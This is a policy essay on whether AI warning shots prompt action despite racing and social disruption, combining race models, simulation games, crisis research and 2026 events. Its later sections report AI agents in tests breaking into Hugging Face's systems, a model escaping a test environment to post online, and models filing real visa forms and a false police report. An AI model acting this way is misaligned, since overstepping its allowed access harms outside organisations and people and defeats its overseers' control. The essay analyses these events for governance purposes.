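A company can believe a warning and still press on because it fears that a rival will get ahead if it stops. States can reason the same way. This racing could make a warning useless even when everyone has noticed it and nobody disputes it. But if the danger looks bad enough, each side would rather stop as long as the other stops too, and then the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to stop.

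### When is it worth pausing?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers are competing to build very powerful AI, and each can either race or pause. Winning is worth 100 (*W*). Losing is worth 20 (*S*), since the loser still benefits from living in a world with the technology. If both race, each wins half the time, and if only one races, it wins. If at least one races, a disaster happens with probability *p*, leaving both with 0. If both pause, they avoid the disaster and have equal chances of winning later, so a joint pause is worth 60 to each.

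Suppose *p* is 0.1. If the rival pauses, a player can expect 60 from pausing and 90 from racing (a 90 percent chance of 100). If the rival races, the player can expect 18 from pausing and 54 from racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both race and expect 54 each, although both would get 60 if they paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a rival pauses, pausing is the best reply when 60 ≥ 100(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.4. For other prizes, the threshold is (*W* − *S*) / 2*W*.

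A warning that raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes a joint pause possible. If the rival pauses, pausing is now worth 60 and racing only 50, so neither player gains by breaking a joint pause. But if the rival races, pausing is worth 10 and racing 30, so neither gains by being the only one to stop. If a player thinks the rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*). Pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. So two players who both put the chance of disaster at 0.5 can still race because each doubts that the other will pause.

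The trust they need depends on what else changes along with the danger.

| Situation | Rival pauses: value of pausing / racing | Rival races: value of pausing / racing | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (*p* = 0.1) | 60 / 90 | 18 / 54 | Pausing never pays |
| After the warning (*p* = 0.5) | 60 / 50 | 10 / 30 | 67% |
| After the warning, losing is worth nothing (*S* = 0) | 50 / 50 | 0 / 25 | 100%, and even then it makes no difference |
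| After the warning, the prize doubles (*W* = 200) | 110 / 100 | 10 / 55 | 82% |
| After the warning, the loser does well (*S* = 60) | 80 / 50 | 30 / 40 | 25% |

Turbulence could plausibly make losing look worse. If AI is already upsetting armies and labour markets, each side can see what being without it would mean. When losing is worth nothing, the same warning leaves a player indifferent between pausing and racing even if the rival is certain to pause, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. A stronger warning could make up for this. If *p* rose to 0.6, a player would again need to be only two-thirds sure that the rival would pause.

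The warning may also raise the prize. An AI system that breaks into a well-defended company alarms people partly because it is so capable, and rivals that read the report learn that the technology is worth more than they thought. Doubling the prize raises the required trust to 82 percent.

The warning doesn't help if only one player believes it. The other still puts *p* at 0.1 and races whatever the believer does, so the believer does better by racing too.

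More rivals also make a pause harder. Suppose the two-thirds threshold still applies, but a developer has five rivals, any one of which could cause the disaster or take the prize by racing. If each rival is 90 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is about 59 percent, which is below the threshold.

A law that always penalizes racing could make trust unnecessary. For pausing to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the penalty has to be above 36 before the warning, but only above 20 after it. So the warning still helps if the players don't trust each other, because it lowers the penalty a government needs to impose.

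Among other things, the example leaves out the drawbacks of pausing itself, since a real pause would delay new medicines as well as dangers. It also makes pausing all or nothing, when a real company can pause for just six weeks.

### Racing with fewer precautions

Real developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

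A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-player example, *S* = 20 corresponds to an enmity of 0.8 and *S* = 0 to an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice alone, for three cases. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets its safety at μ/*en* or 1, whichever is lower. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety is only Δ/*e* (again at most 1). Here Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so it takes hardly any precautions when the runner-up is close.

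With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because adding teams then makes a weak, careless team less likely to win. The danger falls as μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, rises, because teams gain less from cutting corners on safety.

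Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. This is a problem for warnings, because rivals can usually tell how good a company's model is from a report that it has done something alarming. Keeping capabilities secret would avoid that, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and the two-player example shows how much a pause depends on trust. An independent inspector might help by confirming that a company has taken its precautions without publishing what its models can do.

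The model doesn't directly represent warnings. The teams already know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and none of them can decide to stop. The model also assumes that all teams dislike each other equally and choose their precautions at the same time, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge are simplifications. A reader on LessWrong, in *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all, so racing wouldn't remove every precaution. Another suggestion in the discussion was to add a government regulator. Either change would probably lower the figures in the table, though it is hard to say by how much.

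### What players did in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and where to put its research effort, without knowing what the others are choosing. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes with dice.

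*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, staff of think tanks and insurance companies, and, in four games, people from AI companies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of the field.

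When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was and then often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay over safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

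Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a common pattern of instability, in which a global stability score fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, as governments struggled with problems caused by AI that companies had already released. American teams spent many of their turns on elections. Talks between the two governments usually came near the end, under time pressure, and usually failed.

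The game's rules produced some of this apparently strong support for the argument about turbulence. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams had victory conditions and the game had to end, so a team had little to gain by delaying at the end. Players also had no real company or country at stake. After some agreements, the facilitator privately asked each side whether it wanted to cheat. The designers also ran the games and analysed them, partly from memory, because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43.

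So the games can't show how often real governments would break an agreement. They suggest that worrying about AI risk isn't enough to keep people from racing, since many of the players already worried about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also became convinced that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. In the two-player example, such a guarantee raises the value of losing. If losing is worth 60, a player needs to be only 25 percent sure that its rival will pause.

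### What the companies offered in 2026

Employees made their worries about the pace of AI public in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun dates the letter to the end of July 2026 and says public anger about data centres then merged with alarm about misbehaving AI agents.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and thought that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He asked every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce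 the risk.

Racing did not stop Amodei from taking the warning seriously, though a company that only wanted to win might have treated a rival's accident as the rival's problem. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, but he changed his mind after the accident. Much of the response he planned, however, depended on other people.

| Offer | Who made it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
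| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nobody else |
| Delay training the next model, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Anthropic | Nobody else |
| Slow down, as pledged in June | Anthropic | Every rival doing the same |
| Agree common limits on the rate of progress | Amodei | Other companies in democracies, and help from government |
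| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next | Amodei | A law that binds every leading US developer |
| Slow down internationally | Amodei | China, and a way to check compliance |

The offers that depended on nobody else were modest. The evaluators check and report, which doesn't in itself slow anything down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's training delay in November and its 14-day wait slowed the company a little, and that Amodei presented the wait as an experiment. The larger slowdowns all depended on others. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-player example when developers take the danger seriously but don't trust each other, except that real companies can also take small steps alone.

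Even small steps put a company at some disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had done real harm to its competitive position. They said the company has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply, and asked for shared standards that would keep cautious companies from losing out. The players in the two-player example have the same problem, since they can't see *q*.

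Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date for its training run or will see the new one. The blogger had earlier described the June pledge as one that never has to be kept, because at least one rival will never join. He has a point, since a promise that depends on every rival gives the least worried one a veto. But a conditional promise isn't necessarily an excuse. After a serious warning, "we will stop if you do" honestly describes what a player in the example wants, and it becomes useful if somebody can check who has stopped.

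Anthropic's evaluators could do some of that checking. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

### What the rivals said

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and made the same promise about evaluators. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed Amodei, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the industry most of its chips, had opposed slowing down.

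Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Holding them back would not have prevented the incident that worried Amodei, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released.

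Nobody offered to stop outright. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

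Mowshowitz reads the remark about authoritarian states as an objection to pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer matters because a player in the two-player example may refuse to pause for two reasons. It may distrust its rival, or it may think the danger is small (*p* below 0.4). A reliable agreement would remove the first reason but not the second. Amodei's reasons seem to include both, so better verification alone might not persuade him.

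The companies would also need legal permission, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers.

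Their suspicion is reasonable. A joint pause, like a cartel, lasts only if every participant does better by keeping to it. An outsider can tell them apart only by checking whether the companies are using the time to make their systems safer. It counts somewhat in Amodei's favour that he also asked for a law. He argued in September that regulation works best because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November he said only a law could ensure wide compliance.

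### Washington and Beijing

Governments were less willing than the companies to slow down. President Trump called fear of AI a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes both remarks and compares them with a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

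According to that account, the outcome in the Leuven model depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Sometimes both sides race or both pause. Sometimes both would rather pause but fear the other will cheat, as in the two-player example after the warning. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Statements like Trump's and Bessent's put the winner's gain at its maximum, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

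In the two-player example, Trump's and Bessent's remarks amount to saying that losing is worth nothing. But neither man was talking about a country worn out by layoffs or cyberattacks. They appear to think that national power is at stake, and would probably think so in a calm year too. So the American refusal is good evidence that racing can block the response to a warning, but poor evidence that turbulence causes racing.

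It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept Amodei's own plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The limits make sense for the leading country, because a long lead lets it slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But they give China a reason to race, because they make losing more likely and possibly worse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

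Checking compliance would be difficult even if both governments wanted an agreement. Amodei offered the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments might similarly agree to limit the chips a country holds but not what it does with them.

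The two governments did take one step in September. In a November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help because both sides must believe a warning before they can pause together, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a report it received directly as an American company's marketing. But each government would still have to judge for itself whether the other had slowed down.

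## When have crises made it easier to act?

Governments have often done things in a crisis that they could not do in calmer years. If that is the usual pattern, the second premise of the argument about turbulence is wrong, because a decade full of shocks would give them more chances to act on a warning than a quiet one.

### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, worked-out proposals, and politics, such as elections, lobbying and the public mood. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, an idea gets onto the government's agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". In such a window, an event makes a previously blocked measure possible.

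Suppose that a law on dangerous AI can pass only during a policy window, and that windows open at random. The chance that the law passes within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*wst*), where *w* is the number of windows a year and *s* is the share of them that governments manage to use. With a lead time of three years and invented values for the rest, the results are:

| Society | Windows a year | Share used | Chance of passing the law in time |
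|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 50% | 14% |
| Turbulent | 1 | 20% | 45% |
| Very turbulent | 1 | 5% | 14% |

The turbulent society is less than half as likely as the calm one to use any given window, but it gets ten times as many windows and is much more likely to act overall. Turbulence lowers the chance of acting only if it cuts the share of windows used by a larger factor than it multiplies their number. The second premise covers only the share of windows used, not their number.

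But shocks may not often make it easier to act. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether it will change anything. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, notes that many disasters fail to mobilise people enough to change the agenda. In the autumn of 1989, for example, Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina and a major earthquake hit the San Francisco Bay Area, yet three regional planning bodies in those areas kept much the same agendas as before.

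Single events seldom create an opportunity to change policy, according to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite. Experience of a problem usually has to build up first. Congress tightened aviation security within months of the September 11 attacks, but officials had already debated many of the measures after earlier disasters such as the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. A slow takeoff, unlike a sudden one, leaves time for experience to build up. But repeated alarms can wear people out, as false tornado warnings did, so a series of AI incidents will help more if officials work on a proposal after each one.

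In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland names four things that help turn awareness into policy: media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. DeLeo and colleagues add that severe and sudden events tend to have more effect. Officials can present a sudden event as bad luck, which makes it easier to respond without admitting they should have prevented it.

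Attention alone may achieve little if people disagree about the remedy. School shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Governments can also misuse the chance to act that a crisis gives them. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the September 11 attacks revealed no major fault in American emergency management. Congress still moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, and the emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. The agency's decline had begun earlier, when the Bush administration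 cancelled a programme that helped communities reduce disaster damage, and Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency in 2005. But a government alarmed by AI-driven cyberattacks could make a similar mistake, for instance by moving its experts on model deception into cyber defence.

AI turbulence would also last much longer than an oil spill. DeLeo and colleagues found that nearly all the laws Congress passed in the first months of the pandemic dealt with immediate harm, and very few changed how the country would prevent the next pandemic. The crisis had disrupted Congress too, which held only three series of votes between March and June 2020, all on the pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought broader reform was likely once the pandemic receded. In a slow takeoff, though, the most dangerous systems might arrive before the disruption recedes.

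### How a crisis might end a deadlock

*Why are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) gives a more exact account of why some reforms wait for a crisis. It explains why countries put up with large deficits and inflation for years when they would be better off ending them. Each group hopes that another will bear most of the cost of ending them, so the groups try to outlast each other in a "war of attrition", which ends when one gives in and takes the larger share.

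In a simpler model than theirs, two groups each lose *c* a month while the problem continues, and whichever gives in first ends up *D* worse off than if the other had given in first. A group that holds out for another month loses *c*, but gains *D* if the other gives in during that month. In equilibrium the expected gain equals the loss, so each group gives in at a rate of *c*/*D* a month, and the expected wait until one of them does is *D*/(2*c*) months.

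If *D* is 24 and *c* is 1, the expected wait is 12 months. A crisis that raises *c* to 4 shortens the wait to 3 months. Each group expects to lose 12 from waiting in both cases, because the crisis makes each month four times as painful but the wait only a quarter as long. With AI, the shorter wait is still better because a dangerous system might arrive before it ends.

*The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (Drazen and Grilli, 1990) presents a model in which very high inflation gives groups a reason to settle their conflict over reform. In the model, measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as tying payments to prices, raise inflation and delay the reform without making society better off on average. This suggests a drawback to compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI. Compensation might keep a government stable, but it might also reduce the pressure on it to act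 on AI.

The theory works only if the crisis hurts the groups that are delaying action. Layoffs would hurt workers, but the developers and governments that would have to agree to slow down might be earning more than ever, in which case their *c* would barely rise. The advantage of outlasting a rival, *D*, might also grow. If *c* and *D* both quadruple, the expected wait is 12 months again.

Tests of the theory have given mixed results. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found that countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, the extra people pay for foreign currency outside official channels. They found no such pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits or falling output per person. High inflation hurts almost everybody every day, which may be why it forces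 a decision. AI job losses would hurt some people badly and leave others better off, so they look more like the crises that did not lead to reform.

According to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (2012), post-communist countries that suffered more severe crises in the 1990s went on to reform faster, and after a delay their institutions changed more. But most of these countries had recently lost their old rulers, some of whom would presumably have blocked reform. Disruption from AI might not remove anyone who opposes a slowdown.

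The government's strength also matters. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, early in their term, and when they had a large majority and few constraints. Banking crises tend to leave governments with smaller majorities and more divided coalitions, so the same shock can make reform both more urgent and harder to pass. Some research finds that after financial crises, reforms stalled in democracies and went backwards in autocracies.

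*Do Crises Induce Reform?*, a 2017 survey, describes the idea that crises lead to reform as one of the most widely accepted in its field, but says that economists do not yet fully understand the mechanism. The reasoning can also be circular, because people are more likely to remember a bad year as a crisis if a reform followed it.

### Two nuclear crises

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war during the thirteen-day crisis that followed. Within a year they signed two agreements. The first, on 20 June 1963, set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, because messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. The second, signed with Britain on 5 August, was the partial test ban, which still allowed underground tests. The arms race began before the crisis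 and continued after it, so an arms race doesn't rule out every agreement.

The test ban negotiators built on earlier work. Talks had begun in 1958, and on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British had put forward two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. After the crisis it accepted something close to the second, and the final talks took less than two weeks.

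Only months after they had nearly gone to war, the two sides again failed to agree on a complete ban. They could not settle how many inspections to allow each year to catch hidden underground tests. Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Americans wanted at least seven.

The crisis may not have been the only cause of the partial test ban. People had worried about radioactive fallout for years, and Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China. The treaty did not end the arms race. France and China refused to sign, and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for more than twenty years.

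The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One required countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other covered how countries would help each other after an accident.

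More than a hundred countries belonged to the agency, so a measure can pass quickly even with many parties. Experts drafted both conventions in about four weeks that summer, working from guidelines the agency had published in 1984 and 1985. Countries also gave up very little by promising to report an accident. Rules on how they ran their own reactors would have intruded much more, and the agency's members did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

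| Measure | What existed before the crisis | What countries had to give up | Time from crisis to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Proposals | Almost nothing | 8 months |
| Partial test ban | Draft treaty | Tests above ground | 9 months |
| Complete test ban | Draft treaty | All tests, and some secrecy | About 34 years |
| Accident reporting and assistance | Voluntary guidelines | Very little | 5 months |
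| Convention on reactor safety | Voluntary standards | Some control over their own industry | 8 years |

The complete test ban shows that a draft treaty alone wasn't enough. The measures that passed quickly also left each country's position against its rivals more or less unchanged. A hotline for reporting AI incidents resembles these measures, but an agreement to stop training more capable models would be closer to the complete test ban, since it would require more of countries and be harder to verify.

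In both crises, hardly anyone could deny the danger. American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and anybody with a radiation detector could measure the fallout. An incident inside an AI laboratory is much easier to dispute.

Both crises were also short, and the governments that responded to them were firmly in control at home. The crises are good evidence that rivals can act on a frightening warning, but they don't show whether years of layoffs or political unrest beforehand would have helped.

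### Would turbulence bring in more help?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that if AI takeoff is sudden, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the few people who already worry about it have to do most of the work on it. In a slow takeoff, he argued, far more people see the early problems, and companies work on them for ordinary commercial reasons.

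Turbulence can also be a warning. If AI had taken over much of a country's office work, people would find it hard to dismiss the next system as hype, so they could notice and believe a warning about it faster. In the invented timetable for a calm society, those two steps took 6 of the 12 months. Years of visible change might cut them to 1 month, and turbulence could then stretch the remaining steps from 6 months to 11 without delaying the response overall.

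But layoffs show that AI is powerful, and people could accept that without believing that anyone might lose control of it. A government might even decide that the prize is bigger than it had thought, and a bigger prize made a joint pause harder in the two-player example.

Companies also have the most reason to fix faults that bother their customers, which may not include convincing deception by a model. Shlegeris allowed for this. He expected the larger group of researchers to be less cautious than he would like, and wanted people who were already worried to concentrate on problems that industry would not solve by default. His argument gives good reason to expect more research in a slow takeoff, but less reason to expect that anyone will stop when the research turns up something alarming.

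In *Hinges and crises* (2022), Jan Kulveit and a co-author who writes as technicalities expect crises to change less by themselves. They point out that the pandemic made some previously unthinkable policies possible, such as closing borders completely, but that people left many other opportunities unused. Whether anyone can use an opportunity may depend on what they have prepared, such as a draft proposal, a team of experts able to advise, or a network of contacts. Kulveit and his co-author think people who worry about the long-term future are practised at work that takes years or decades, such as building a research field, and much less practised at acting within weeks or days. The nuclear agreements fit this account better than they fit a general hope that crises help, since the quick ones built on earlier work.

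In the discussion below the post, Kulveit lists several ways in which AI might change the world gradually. In one, a narrow AI system causes a major cyber disaster and the world reacts. In another, specialised systems speed up technologies such as fusion, and the visible results lead to regulation. In a third, AI built for persuasion destabilises politics and perhaps sets off a war between great powers. The first two could open a policy window, but the third would damage the institutions that need to use one. The effect of turbulence therefore depends on its kind as well as its amount, and a society could easily get several kinds at once.

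### Conditions to check

The evidence suggests six questions to ask about any measure after a shock. They come from a fairly small number of cases, and nobody has tested them as a set, but observers can answer most of them within weeks. The more often the answer is yes, the more likely the disruption is to help.

1. Did the shock come from the danger that the measure addresses? The September 11 attacks did not come from a failure of disaster relief, and the changes that followed made disaster relief worse.
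2. Did somebody write down a version of the measure before the shock? A draft or a set of guidelines counts, but a general call for action doesn't.
3. Can people outside the organisation involved confirm what happened? Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl without asking Moscow.
4. Does delay hurt the people who can block the measure? Harm to everybody else puts much less pressure on them.
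5. Can the parties agree without falling behind their rivals or letting inspectors into places they want to keep secret? The complete test ban failed on this point.
6. Does the government have the votes, and enough time left in office, to carry the measure through?

Suppose AI causes mass layoffs and someone proposes an international limit on training new models. The layoffs did not come from a loss of control, so the first answer is no. The companies and governments that could block the limit may be profiting from AI, and any country that accepted it might fear falling behind, so the fourth and fifth answers are probably also no. The same layoffs could make it much easier to pass a tax on companies that replaced their staff with AI.

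## What did governments and developers do after AI agents attacked real organisations?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and other developers later disclosed that their models had also got into outside systems during tests.

The attack harmed a real company but was far from a catastrophe, so it was a warning shot. It came in a year when fears about jobs, disputes over data centres and intense competition between developers were already straining politics. It is the closest thing so far to a test of whether people can act on a warning during social disruption.

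OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on 21 July. The table counts the days from then.

| Date | Measure | Days | Force, and position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | 2 | Proposed |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 28 | Voluntary, and over |
| September | Two California laws on checking AI systems | 42–71 | Binding |
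| By 21 September | Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill | 62 | Proposed |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 66–69 | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | 70 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee hearing | 71 | No legal force |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry | 71 | Binding demands for evidence, no charges |
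| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill | 72 | Proposed |
| 4 October | President Trump sets up a task force under Jay Clayton | 75 | Advisory, with a report due in February 2027 |
| 16 October | Federal agencies publish advice on handling incidents in training | 87 | Voluntary |
| 18 November | California's governor publishes plans for mandatory testing and shutdown powers | 120 | Proposed |
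| January 2027 | Democrats take over both houses of Congress | 166 | Plans only |

Washington and California produced most of these measures in less than 6 months, the time the calm society in the invented timetable needed just to notice and believe a warning. But California passed the only new statutes, and Congress had passed none of its bills.

### Was the warning noticed?

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI said anything. Klonick (2026) recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, when it only suspected that a leading AI company's model was responsible.

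Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. She says no frontier AI policy would have required anyone to tell even a government agency. The rules focused on models about to be released, and OpenAI was using one of the models involved in the attack only internally.

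Other incidents took much longer to become public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, which the company also disclosed in October. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies often reported such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

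The attack came to light in large part because the victim detected it. A system that misbehaved without hurting an outsider could have gone unreported for far longer. OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found and disclosed three break-ins.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that officials had already missed several warnings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used AI against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, and hardly anyone in AI policy reacted. In April Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on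 public web pages without being told to.

If these count as the same warning, officials took about eight months to notice it. But people chose the targets in the Chinese and Mexican cases, so those cases were warnings more about misuse than about losing control. The Mythos case is much closer to what happened in July, and it got little attention.

The essay suggests two reasons why the July attack got attention. It made a good story, and OpenAI said it mattered, whereas Anthropic had described the Mythos episode deep inside a 244-page document and smaller security firms had publicised the Mexican attacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, thinks the earlier events helped, because Mythos had already alarmed American regulators and the July attack followed within months. His account fits the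 research on disasters, where a single event is seldom enough to prompt action.

Poor presentation and the lack of a duty to report explain most of what officials missed, and none of the reasons was that they were too busy to look.

### Was it believed?

Hardly anyone denied that the attack had happened, but people disagreed about what it meant. Klonick, a law professor, describes three readings. Optimists admired how capable the models were. One of them, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the episode "quite mind-blowing". People who worry about human extinction saw the loss of control they had predicted. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had simply been careless. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

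Some members of the public dismissed the story. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects their arguments that it was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, and that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. Its writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and harmed a partner, and that a company under attack doesn't much care whether its attacker is sentient.

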